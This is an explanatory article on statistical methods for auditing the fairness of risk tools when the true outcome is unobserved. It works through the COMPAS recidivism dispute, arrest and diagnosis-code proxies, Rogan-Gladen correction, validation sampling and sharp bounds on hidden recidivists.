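# Outcome misclassification methods for auditing algorithmic fairness when the true label is unobserved

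## Fairness audits when the true outcome is not recorded

A fairness audit of a decision tool checks whether the tool makes mistakes more often about one group of people than about another. The tool might be a score that estimates which defendants will commit another offence, or a model that identifies patients with an undiagnosed disease. To count the tool's mistakes, an auditor needs to know the true outcome for each person, which is often unknown. Police files record arrests, but many offences never lead to one, and hospital files contain no diagnosis for patients who were never tested. Outcome misclassification methods are statistical techniques for auditing a tool with such records. They treat the record as an error-prone measurement of the true outcome and estimate how often the record is wrong in each group.

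The true outcome, Y, is the event the audit is about, such as an offence or a disease. It equals 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A proxy, Y*, is a recorded label, recommendation or decision that an analyst uses in place of Y. The audited tool, Ŷ, is the classifier whose fairness is in question. If the tool produces a score, Ŷ = 1 means the score exceeds some cut-off. Symbols vary in the literature, and *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) uses Y and Y* the other way round. A gold standard is a measurement that analysts accept as the true outcome. A naive analysis treats the proxy as a gold standard.

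### Error rates and the criteria built on them

A confusion matrix sorts people by what was true of them and by what the tool predicted.

| | Tool does not flag (Ŷ = 0) | Tool flags (Ŷ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome absent (Y = 0) | true negative (TN) | false positive (FP) |
| Outcome present (Y = 1) | false negative (FN) | true positive (TP) |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags, TP / (TP + FN), and the false negative rate (FNR) is one minus sensitivity. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool does not flag, TN / (TN + FP), and the false positive rate (FPR) is one minus specificity. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, TP / (TP + FP). Prevalence, p, is the share of a whole group with Y = 1. These terms can also describe a proxy for the outcome. For example, the sensitivity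 of arrest as a record of offending is the share of offenders whom the police arrest.

Most fairness criteria require one or more of these numbers to be equal across groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines the common ones. Error rate balance, also called equalized odds, requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values. Calibration requires that, among people with the same score, the same fraction of each group have the outcome. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, because two groups may have different mixes of scores above the cut-off. Statistical parity requires only that the tool flag the same share of each group. The other criteria all need Y, but an auditor can check statistical parity without any outcome data, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*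 (2026) points out. However, statistical parity is hard to defend where the groups might really differ, and Chouldechova sets it aside for recidivism.

### The COMPAS dispute

The usual example is COMPAS, a risk score that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. In 2016, reporters at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a medium or high score as a prediction of recidivism, and a new arrest within two years as recidivism. Among defendants with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants had a medium or high score.

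| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejects that conclusion on the grounds that the tool satisfied predictive parity, meaning that a medium or high score corresponded to roughly the same chance of a new arrest for Black and white defendants. ProPublica replied that this might satisfy the judges who use the tool, but that a defendant wrongly classed as a future criminal would see it very differently.

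Chouldechova showed that the two findings go together. In a group with prevalence p, true positives make up a share p(1 − FNR) of everyone. By the definition of PPV, each true positive brings with it (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing by the share of people without the outcome, 1 − p, gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value but different prevalences, they cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. In a medical example from *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020), a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a positive predictive value of 50% in a group with 20% prevalence and about 63% in a group with 30% prevalence. Adjusting the test to give both groups the same positive predictive value raises the second group's false positive rate from 20% to about 39%.

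The p in this formula is the prevalence of whatever outcome the audit uses, which for both ProPublica and Northpointe was rearrest. The differences in prevalence that many readers took to explain the differences in error rates are therefore differences in rearrest. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a separate problem, a data-processing error that inflated the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the predictive values but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Correcting the error leaves rearrest as the outcome, but Chouldechova says plainly that the outcome of interest is reoffending, which nobody observed.

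### Why the true outcome is missing

When the true outcome is not recorded, the data usually contain a proxy for it. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, use the term label bias for systematic error in such a proxy. Their examples are arrest as a proxy for criminal behaviour and medical spending as a proxy for medical need. Paulus and Kent give the further example of cancer diagnosis. Affluent communities get more screening, which inflates their recorded rates of thyroid and breast cancer relative to those of underserved communities. A model trained on these records could direct still more screening to the people who already get most of it.

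Arrest records can miss a large share of offences. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. A low clearance rate would distort a comparison between groups less if police missed the same share of offences in each. Misclassification is called differential when its rates differ between groups. There is good evidence of this for arrests, although the direction is less obvious than one might expect. For drug offences, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so.

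*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one offender and one victim, that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was wider for robbery (36% and 19%) and narrower for murder (73% and 67%). Much of the overall gap comes from where offences happen. In Memphis, where 89% of simple-assault offenders were Black, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each of the two areas, arrest rates were similar for Black and white offenders. These arrest rates are probably higher than the rates for all offences, because the data leave out crimes that nobody reported.

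This evidence makes it hard to accept simple claims about the direction of bias in the COMPAS data. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) write in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffence. They also note that there are reliable data on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. Their claim about reoffence therefore depends on an assumption about how arrests relate to offences, and the violent-crime figures suggest that the right assumption varies by offence and city.

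In other cases the decision hides the outcome. Detained defendants cannot miss a court date, so their files contain no missed dates, whatever they would have done if released. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for people who received a certain decision, such as release or a loan. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) writes the recorded outcome as D × Y, where D is 1 for release and 0 for detention, and Y is the outcome if the defendant is released. Looking only at released defendants does not solve the problem, because judges try to release the people they think are safe. Medicine has a similar problem, called verification bias, because only patients whom a doctor selects for the definitive test get a confirmed disease status.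 Statisticians described it in 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026).

Selective labels differ from a faulty proxy because the recorded labels may be perfectly accurate but come from the wrong sample. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the difficulty to evaluation data that come from the decision system people hope to improve. A separate group of methods uses the outcomes of released defendants. A dataset can have both selective labels and a faulty proxy, since a released defendant may offend without being caught.

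Finally, some datasets have no follow-up for anyone. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) analysed 1,990 defendants in Prince William County, Virginia. The data included the recommendation of a risk tool, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI), and the judge's decision to release or detain each defendant, but no record of later offences or missed court dates. The tool recommended detention for 259 people and the judges detained 1,038. If the recommendation and the decision both measure the same event, at least one of them is wrong for at least 779 people, and the data don't show which.

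### The proxy as yardstick and as the thing judged

The COMPAS dispute used rearrest as a proxy for reoffending to assess whether the risk score was fair. An auditor in that position treats errors in the proxy as a nuisance to remove. The Virginia study uses the tool's recommendation and the judge's decision as imperfect evidence of who would have failed to appear or reoffended, but it also evaluates them, so their error rates are themselves the result. For example, one minus the specificity of a judge's detention decisions is the share detained among defendants who would have appeared in court and not reoffended.

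This example shows how badly an audit can mislead when it uses arrests to measure reoffending. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 400 reoffend. In both groups, the tool flags 70% of those who reoffend and 20% of those who do not. It therefore treats the groups identically, with a true predictive value of 280/400, or 70%, in each. The auditor sees only arrests. The police never arrest an innocent person, so misclassification is one-sided, but they catch 90% of reoffenders in group A and 60% in group B. Suppose also that arrest and flag are conditionally independent given reoffending, so the tool is as likely to flag reoffenders whom the police miss as those they catch.

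| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 400 | 400 |
| Arrested | 360 | 240 |
| Flagged and arrested | 252 | 168 |
| Flagged and not arrested | 148 | 232 |
| All not arrested | 640 | 760 |
| Apparent false positive rate | 23.1% | 30.5% |
| Apparent predictive value | 63% | 42% |

In group B, 160 reoffenders escape arrest and are counted as non-offenders. The tool correctly flagged 112 of them, but the naive analysis counts these 112 as false positives. In group A, only 28 people are miscounted this way. A tool that performs equally well in both groups therefore looks unfair to group B by both error rate balance and predictive parity. The apparent false negative rate stays at its true value of 30% in both groups, but only because of conditional independence. If reoffenders who escape arrest also tend to get low scores, that rate is wrong too.

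The same arithmetic can hide a real disparity. If the tool's true false positive rate is 20% in group A and 10.6% in group B, and everything else is unchanged, the false positive rate measured against arrests is 23.1% in both groups.

The counts for group B are equally consistent with a second explanation, in which the police catch every reoffender, only 24% of the group reoffends, and the tool's false positive rate really is 30.5%. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes the general point that label bias cannot be observed from purely observational data. In statistical terms, the error rates are not identified, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind, together with the assumptions made so far, would not determine them uniquely.

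Researchers can measure the distortion by deliberately corrupting good labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) does this for models that mark out regions of an image, and compares how well the model's regions overlap with the labelled ones in two subgroups. On a set of face images, raising the corruption level from 50% to 75% reduced the gap between subgroups from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels, but the gap measured against the clean labels grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

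### What the methods assume

When several explanations fit the data equally well, an analyst needs outside information or assumptions to choose between them, and the methods differ mainly in which ones they use. The most demanding methods require the proxy's sensitivity and specificity in each group, perhaps from a study that checked some of the records against a gold standard. Correcting the tool's error rates is then mostly algebra. An analyst who can only put a limit on the amount of misclassification gets a range for each error rate, as in Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova's reanalysis of COMPAS.

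Other methods estimate the proxy's error rates from the data, which requires different assumptions. With a single proxy, the analyst needs a statistical model of how personal characteristics relate to the outcome and to the errors in the record. Several proxies provide more information because their pattern of agreement is evidence about the outcome, provided that their errors are independent given the true outcome or that the analyst can model the dependence. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues had to model the dependence because the Virginia judges saw the tool's recommendation before they decided. Methods for selective labels usually treat the recorded outcomes of released defendants as correct and make assumptions about how judges chose whom to release.

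## Correcting error rates when the proxy's accuracy is known

An auditor who knows the proxy's sensitivity and specificity in each group can use a correction from medical screening. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, pointed out that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and derived the correction.

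### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Write Se and Sp for the proxy's sensitivity and specificity in one group, p for the true prevalence, and p* for the share of the group that the proxy labels "yes". Some of these people have the outcome and the proxy detects it. They make up a share Se × p of the group. The rest do not have the outcome and the proxy is wrong about them, which adds (1 − Sp)(1 − p). Therefore

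p* = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p),

and solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

p = (p* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

The denominator of the Rogan-Gladen estimator is Youden's J, which is zero for a label no better than chance. Such a label produces the same share of "yes" answers whatever the true prevalence is, so the data can't be used to estimate prevalence. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, also note that some combinations of sensitivity and specificity give an estimated prevalence below 0 or above 1. For example, if a record labels 30% of people "yes" and its specificity is above 0.7, its sensitivity must be at least 0.3, because a lower value could not have produced the data.

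In the background section's two-group example, Se is 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B. There are no false arrests, so Sp = 1 and the estimator reduces to p*/Se. This gives 0.36/0.9 = 0.40 for group A and 0.24/0.6 = 0.40 for group B, which is the true prevalence in both groups.

### From prevalence to the tool's error rates

The same reasoning works for the people the tool flags. Some of them have the outcome, and the proxy detects a share Se of those. The others do not, and the proxy wrongly labels a share 1 − Sp of them "yes":

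P(Ŷ=1, Y*=1) = Se × P(Ŷ=1, Y=1) + (1 − Sp) × P(Ŷ=1, Y=0).

The last probability equals P(Ŷ=1) − P(Ŷ=1, Y=1), so

P(Ŷ=1, Y=1) = [P(Ŷ=1, Y*=1) − (1 − Sp) × P(Ŷ=1)] / (Se + Sp − 1).

P(Ŷ=1, Y=1) is the share of the group that the tool flags correctly. Dividing it by p gives the tool's sensitivity, and dividing it by P(Ŷ=1) gives the positive predictive value. The false positive rate is [P(Ŷ=1) − P(Ŷ=1, Y=1)] / (1 − p).

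| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, P(Ŷ=1) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Flagged and arrested, P(Ŷ=1, Y*=1) | 0.252 | 0.168 |
| Flagged and reoffended, P(Ŷ=1, Y=1) | 0.252/0.9 = 0.28 | 0.168/0.6 = 0.28 |
| Corrected sensitivity | 0.28/0.40 = 0.70 | 0.28/0.40 = 0.70 |
| Corrected false positive rate | 0.12/0.60 = 0.20 | 0.12/0.60 = 0.20 |

The naive false positive rates were 23.1% and 30.5%, so the correction removes a disparity that was never there.

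Medical statisticians use an equivalent formula to evaluate a new test against an imperfect older one. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) applies it to a cell test for precancerous changes in HIV patients, judged against a biopsy with a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 91%. The cell test appeared to find 65% of cases when compared with the biopsy, and the correction raised this estimate to 89%.

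Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives an example in which a reference test classes 50 of 110 patients as diseased. A new test is also positive for 50 patients, including 38 of those the reference test classed as diseased. If the reference test has 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, correction raises the new test's sensitivity from 76% to 91% and its specificity from 80% to 86%. For a reference test with 75% sensitivity and 90% specificity, Sherwin reports that the new test's corrected specificity is 100%. The formula actually gives 101.5%, because it yields about 51 true positives out of only 50 positive results. An impossible estimate can mean that the assumed rates are wrong or that the two tests share errors, but it can also arise by chance in a small sample. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found in simulations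 that impossible estimates could occur when prevalence was below 10% or above 90%.

### When the tool and the proxy share errors

The derivation uses the same Se for flagged people as for everyone else in the group, which requires conditional independence. Sherwin considers this assumption reasonable when two tests work by different mechanisms. It is much less reasonable for a risk score trained on arrest records. The score may have learned what predicts arrest, such as living in a heavily policed area, and would then tend to miss the same reoffenders as the police.

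Suppose that in both groups the tool still flags 70% of reoffenders and 20% of everyone else, but that its flag rate is 25 percentage points higher for reoffenders the police catch than for those they don't catch.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate, arrested reoffenders | 72.5% | 80% |
| Flag rate, reoffenders not arrested | 47.5% | 55% |
| True sensitivity | 70% | 70% |
| Corrected sensitivity | 72.5% | 80% |
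| True false positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Naive false positive rate | 21.7% | 27.4% |
| Corrected false positive rate | 18.3% | 13.3% |

The tool is neither harsher nor more lenient on group B, but the naive analysis makes it look harsher, and the correction, even with exactly the right arrest rates, makes it look more lenient. The corrected sensitivity is too high because, without false arrests, it equals the flag rate among people the police arrested. The auditor could not detect the problem from the counts of flags and arrests, which would fit just as well if the errors were independent and the tool had different error rates. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations, where the correction failed unless the correlation between the two tests' errors was close to zero.

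Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, derive a correction from the very different assumption that the tool's prediction adds no information about the true outcome once the recorded label is known, because the tool learned only from the records. The true sensitivity then equals Se times the flag rate among people with a recorded "yes", plus (1 − Se) times the flag rate among people with a recorded "no". In the original example, this correction gives a sensitivity of 65% in group A and 54% in group B, and leaves the false positive rates at 23.1% and 30.5%. The counts and arrest rates therefore imply that the tool is unfair under this assumption, although they imply that it is fair under the other one.

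This assumption is hard to accept for most audits, because a tool that predicts arrest from a person's history will usually also give some indication of which unarrested people offended. The assumption also conflicts with the paper's own model of the labels, in which the chance of an error depends only on the true label and the group. Under that model, the tool and the record err independently, and the inversion formula is correct.

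In one experiment that does not rely on the disputed step, they flipped 30% of the women's labels in a standard income dataset, then trained a classifier to have equal sensitivity for women and men. The false positive rate for men, whose labels were unchanged, rose from 47% to 84%. Forcing a classifier to pass an audit that ignores label errors can therefore harm the group with more accurate labels.

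### Sampling error and wrong rates

Dividing by J magnifies chance variation. With known rates, the variance of the corrected prevalence in a sample of n people is

p*(1 − p*) / (n × J²).

For 1,000 people with a true prevalence of 40%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points if everyone has a gold-standard label. With group B's arrest records, where J is 0.6, it is 4.4 points. With a proxy that has 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity, J is 0.2 and the margin is 15.5 points. If both are 55%, the margin is 31 points, which makes the estimate nearly useless. The tool's corrected error rates have the same denominator, and a comparison between groups combines the uncertainty of both.

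The rates themselves are usually estimates, which adds two terms to the variance:

Se(1 − Se)p² / (m × J²) + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − p)² / (r × J²).

Here m and r are the numbers of people with and without the outcome whose records someone has checked. Edwards and colleagues illustrate the effect with a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier study had found that this kind of test detected 208 of 221 infections and correctly gave negative results for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people, one of whom had a false positive. When an outcome is rare, most people are at risk of a false positive, so a small error in the specificity can greatly change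 the corrected prevalence.

Larger samples do not help if the assumed rates are wrong, and a correction that ignores differences between groups can make a fairness audit less accurate than no correction. In the two-group example, police arrested 600 of the 800 reoffenders, or 75%. An auditor who knew only this overall figure and applied it to both groups would compute false positive rates of 12.3% for group A and 25.9% for group B. The true gap is zero, but this gap of 13.6 points is almost twice the naive gap of 7.4 points, even though the 75% is correct on average.

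Correcting with the wrong arrest rates can also hide a disparity. In the background section's second scenario, the tool's actual false positive rate was 20% in group A and 10.6% in group B. If the auditor put group B's arrest rate at 84% instead of the true 60%, the corrected false positive rate would be 20% in both groups.

### Where the rates come from

For a commercial medical test, an auditor may find published accuracy figures, as Edwards and colleagues did. These figures must apply to the people in the audit, which is less certain if the original study tested a different population. For a record such as an arrest or a diagnosis code, the figures usually come from a validation sample, a set of cases checked against a gold standard. Luan and colleagues (2005) cite such figures for survey reports of farm injuries, which had a specificity of 98.3% but a sensitivity of 68.9%. Respondents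 may have ignored minor injuries or not known about injuries to other household members.

Many validation studies check only the records that the proxy labels positive. This takes less work, but it measures the proxy's positive predictive value and not how many positive cases the proxy missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a classifier of job advertisements that missed half of the postings that employers had listed as remote. Checking only its positive labels could not have detected this.

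A proxy can miss more cases than it records. In *Addressing bias due to measurement error of an outcome with unknown sensitivity*, Limoncella, Grilli and colleagues (2024) checked all 34 patients with a hospital code for angioedema, a type of swelling, and confirmed 12 cases. They then sampled 96 of 451 patients with codes for related reactions and found 8 more cases, which suggests about 38 among the 451. The angioedema code therefore identified at most about a quarter of cases, and fewer if some cases had neither kind of code.

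When "yes" records are rare, checking a larger share of them makes sense. *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification* (2023) finds that the most efficient designs oversample the less frequent recorded value. The analyst must then weight the checked cases back to their real proportions before calculating sensitivity or specificity.

### The hepatitis C study

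Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, studied diagnosis codes for chronic hepatitis C at an American urban health centre. Of 3,773 patients, 77 had a code, and chart reviews and follow-up confirmed the infection in 47 of them. To find out how many infections the codes missed, the researchers used a later period in which the centre offered screening to every adult. Among 341 patients without a code who took the test, 5 were infected. In the combined validation sample of 418 patients, the codes had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 92%.

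The researchers then split the sample by race and reported a sensitivity of 74% for white patients and 93% for non-white patients. Non-white patients were 1.73 times as likely as white patients to have a hepatitis C diagnosis in the uncorrected records, but the ratio fell to 1.03 after correction, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.86. The apparent racial difference in infection could be a difference in recording. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that staff may have been more likely to check non-white patients for the virus.

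The evidence for the difference in sensitivity is very weak. To avoid tiny cell counts, the researchers enlarged the validation sample 100-fold before splitting it by race. The enlarged data contain 805 infected white patients, who represent about 8 real people. The reported interval for their sensitivity, 71% to 77%, is too narrow because it was calculated as if each copy were a separate patient. With 6 of 8 infections coded, a standard exact interval runs from about 35% to 97%. The whole sample has only five missed infections, about two among white patients and three among non-white patients, and the racial gap depends on how those five happened to be divided between the groups. The interval around the corrected ratio of 1.03 is also too narrow because of the copying.

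The sensitivities have a second problem, because patients with a code make up 18% of the validation sample but only 2% of the clinic's patients. A specificity of 92% would mean that about 8% of uninfected patients have a false code, which is impossible when only 2% of all patients have any code. With the reported rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a prevalence of about −7%.

Weighting the sample back to the clinic's proportions changes the estimates. If 5 in 341 uncoded patients are infected, the 3,696 uncoded patients include about 54 infections, so the codes identified 47 of about 101, a sensitivity of roughly 46%. The specificity is 99%. The same calculation by race gives sensitivities of very roughly 20% for white patients and 57% for non-white patients, still based on five missed infections.

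This second problem does not affect the corrected risk ratio because Goldstein and colleagues calculated it without using sensitivity and specificity. They estimated the probability of infection for patients with and without a code in each racial group, then used those probabilities to simulate each patient's true status 1,000 times. Oversampling coded patients does not distort these probabilities. An auditor who put the published 74% and 93% into the inversion formula would still have the problem.

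### Regression and direct use of gold-standard labels

Correcting groups one at a time becomes impractical when the proxy's accuracy also depends on age, neighbourhood or type of offence. Neuhaus (1999), in *Bias and efficiency loss due to misclassified responses in binary regression*, studied what happens when a regression has a misclassified outcome. For a person with characteristics x, the Rogan-Gladen relation becomes

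P(Y*=1 | x) = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × P(Y=1 | x).

The analyst chooses a model for the true outcome, usually a logistic curve, inserts the known Se and Sp, and finds the coefficients that best fit the recorded labels. If x includes the tool's flag and the person's group, the fitted model gives the tool's predictive value in each group, which the analyst can use to calculate the other error rates.

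The equation also shows that when the proxy's errors are unrelated to x, a naive regression shrinks every difference in probability by the factor J, so a true difference of 10 percentage points appears as 6 if J is 0.6. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* credits this result to Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998) and extends the analysis to errors that do depend on x. Such errors can make a regression show a difference where none exists, such as the 12-point gap in arrests between groups A and B.

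In *Validation data-based adjustments for outcome misclassification in logistic regression*, Lyles and colleagues (2011) let sensitivity and specificity vary with personal characteristics and estimate them together with the model for the true outcome. They use both the true and recorded outcomes for people in the validation sample, and only the recorded outcome for everyone else. The rates don't have to be fixed in advance, but the validation sample must be large enough to estimate how they vary.

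If the validation sample comes from the audit population and includes the tool's predictions, the auditor can avoid the inversion formula. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, use the checked cases to model how the true outcome in each group depends on the tool's score and other variables, which could include a recorded proxy. They then fill in the expected outcome for everyone else and compute the error rates from the filled-in data. The method does not require the tool and the proxy to err independently, because the checked cases show how both relate to the true outcome. Its main requirement is that the auditor choose the cases to check at random, or correct for how they were chosen.

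Gao and Gronsbell audited a model that identifies depression from hospital discharge summaries, using 872 patients with gold-standard labels and 28,766 without. They found no statistically significant difference between white and non-white patients in sensitivity or false positive rate. Adding the unlabelled patients cut the variance of the estimated differences by at least 43.5% compared with using the labelled patients alone, but the gold-standard sample is still the main limit on what the audit can detect.

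### Labels from language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied the Rogan-Gladen estimator to labels produced by large language models, often when one model grades another's answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the grading model's sensitivity and specificity from a set of human-labelled answers, then corrects the share of answers it marks as right. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator's large-sample distribution. Both papers concern the accuracy of models, but an auditor who used a language model to fill in missing outcomes would need to apply the same method of correction within each group.

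*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a single set of human labels can be reused across different graded models only if the grader's error rates stay the same. Reusing one set across demographic groups would likewise assume equal error rates across groups, which the 75% arrest rate showed to be dangerous. The evidence on whether this assumption holds is mixed. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's labels with those of individual human evaluators. In one dataset, the model's labels differed from 38% of those from Black evaluators and 23% to 30% of those from other ethnic groups. In two others, its error rate did not differ between groups.

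When a language model supplies the proxy labels, it may be harder to ensure that their errors are independent of the audited tool's than with arrests or diagnosis codes, particularly if the tool is also a language model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that combining graders from different model families does not make their errors independent when they share a prompt. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes that in content moderation, if a model mislabels high-risk posts more often, error rates from a convenience sample will give the wrong correction. The same pattern in an audit of a risk score would violate conditional independence, because the labels would be less accurate for the people the tool flags.

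The human labels can also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that the inversion formula can correct a grader's error rates for annotators' mistakes if the annotators' own error rates are known and the grader and annotators err independently. The auditor then needs another source of truth to find out how often the annotators are wrong.

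## Bounding error rates when only the amount of misclassification is assumed

Using the wrong arrest rates in the correction formula can leave an auditor further from the truth than using the uncorrected records, and for most offences nobody knows the right rates. A sensitivity analysis does not require these rates. The auditor assumes that the records miss a certain amount of offending, calculates the full range of error rates the tool could then have, and repeats the calculation for larger and smaller amounts. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova brought this approach to fairness audits from causal inference, where researchers often report how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to overturn a finding.

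### Hidden recidivists

Their analysis uses rearrest as a proxy for reoffending, the true outcome. They call a person who reoffends without being rearrested a hidden recidivist, and write α for the share of a group who are hidden recidivists. If 51% of white defendants reoffend and police rearrest 39% of white defendants, α is 0.12. Because α is a share of the whole group, it is smaller than the share of reoffenders whom the police miss, which here is 0.12/0.51, or about 24%.

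The tool's error rates depend on α and on how many of the hidden recidivists it flagged. Let α₁ be the share of the group who are hidden recidivists the tool flagged, and α₀ the share who are hidden recidivists it did not flag, so that α₀ + α₁ = α. The auditor can observe four shares of the group, p₀₀, p₀₁, p₁₀ and p₁₁, where the first subscript is 1 for people with a new arrest and the second is 1 for people the tool flagged.

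| | Tool does not flag | Tool flags |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded: no new arrest | p₀₀ | p₀₁ |
| Recorded: new arrest | p₁₀ | p₁₁ |
| True: did not reoffend | p₀₀ − α₀ | p₀₁ − α₁ |
| True: reoffended | p₁₀ + α₀ | p₁₁ + α₁ |

Correcting the record moves each hidden recidivist from the non-offenders to the reoffenders. The tool's flag does not change, so the person stays in the same column.

### Deriving the bounds

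The true error rates follow from the lower half of the table:

FPR = (p₀₁ − α₁) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

FNR = (p₁₀ + α₀) / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α)

PPV = (p₁₁ + α₁) / (p₀₁ + p₁₁)

Once the auditor fixes α, the denominators are fixed too, and only the split between α₀ and α₁ can vary. Each rate therefore reaches its extremes when the tool flagged all of the hidden recidivists or none of them:

(p₀₁ − α) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α) ≤ FPR ≤ p₀₁ / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

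p₁₀ / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α) ≤ FNR ≤ (p₁₀ + α) / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α)

p₁₁ / (p₀₁ + p₁₁) ≤ PPV ≤ (p₁₁ + α) / (p₀₁ + p₁₁)

This result, Theorem 3.2 of the paper, holds as long as α is no larger than either p₀₀ or p₀₁, since the hidden recidivists have to fit among the people with no new arrest. The bounds are sharp, meaning some possible population reaches each end of each range, so narrowing them requires further assumptions.

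ProPublica's counts for white defendants give p₀₀ = 0.464, p₀₁ = 0.142, p₁₀ = 0.188 and p₁₁ = 0.206. The table applies the formulas to these shares and, like the paper's main analysis, treats the arrest records of Black defendants as complete.

| | Reoffenders the police miss | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants, α = 0 | 0% | 23.5% | 47.7% | 59% |
| White defendants, α = 0.05 | 11% | 16.6–25.6% | 42.3–53.6% | 59–74% |
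| White defendants, α = 0.12 | 23% | 4.6–29.2% | 36.6–59.9% | 59–94% |
| Black defendants | 0% | 44.9% | 28.0% | 63% |

### COMPAS with equal offence rates

At α = 0.12, white defendants reoffend as often as Black defendants, but the gaps in error rates remain. Under a common reading of the COMPAS dispute, these gaps merely reflected a difference in recidivism and so should disappear at this point. The false positive rate for white defendants is at most 29.2%, against 44.9% for Black defendants, and the false negative rate is at least 36.6%, against 28.0%. Only the predictive values can become equal, which happens if the tool flagged about 11% of the hidden recidivists.

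No value of α would equalise the false negative rates. Even if every white defendant who was flagged but not rearrested had reoffended undetected, the rate for white defendants would fall only to 35%.

Whether each gap is wider or narrower than it looked depends on the share of hidden recidivists whom the tool flags. The recorded false positive rate is a weighted average of that share and the true false positive rate. If the tool flags more than 23.5% of the hidden recidivists, the true false positive rate for white defendants is below 23.5%, and the gap with Black defendants is wider than ProPublica reported. The true false negative rate is a weighted average of the rates for reoffenders whom the police caught and those they missed. If the tool flags fewer than 52.3% of the hidden recidivists, the true rate exceeds the recorded 47.7%, and the gap in false negative rates is also wider than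 reported. Both gaps are therefore wider if the share is between 23.5% and 52.3%. Outside that range, one widens and the other narrows, so the two can never both narrow. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova prove that the same holds for any tool that flags people with a new arrest more often than people without one.

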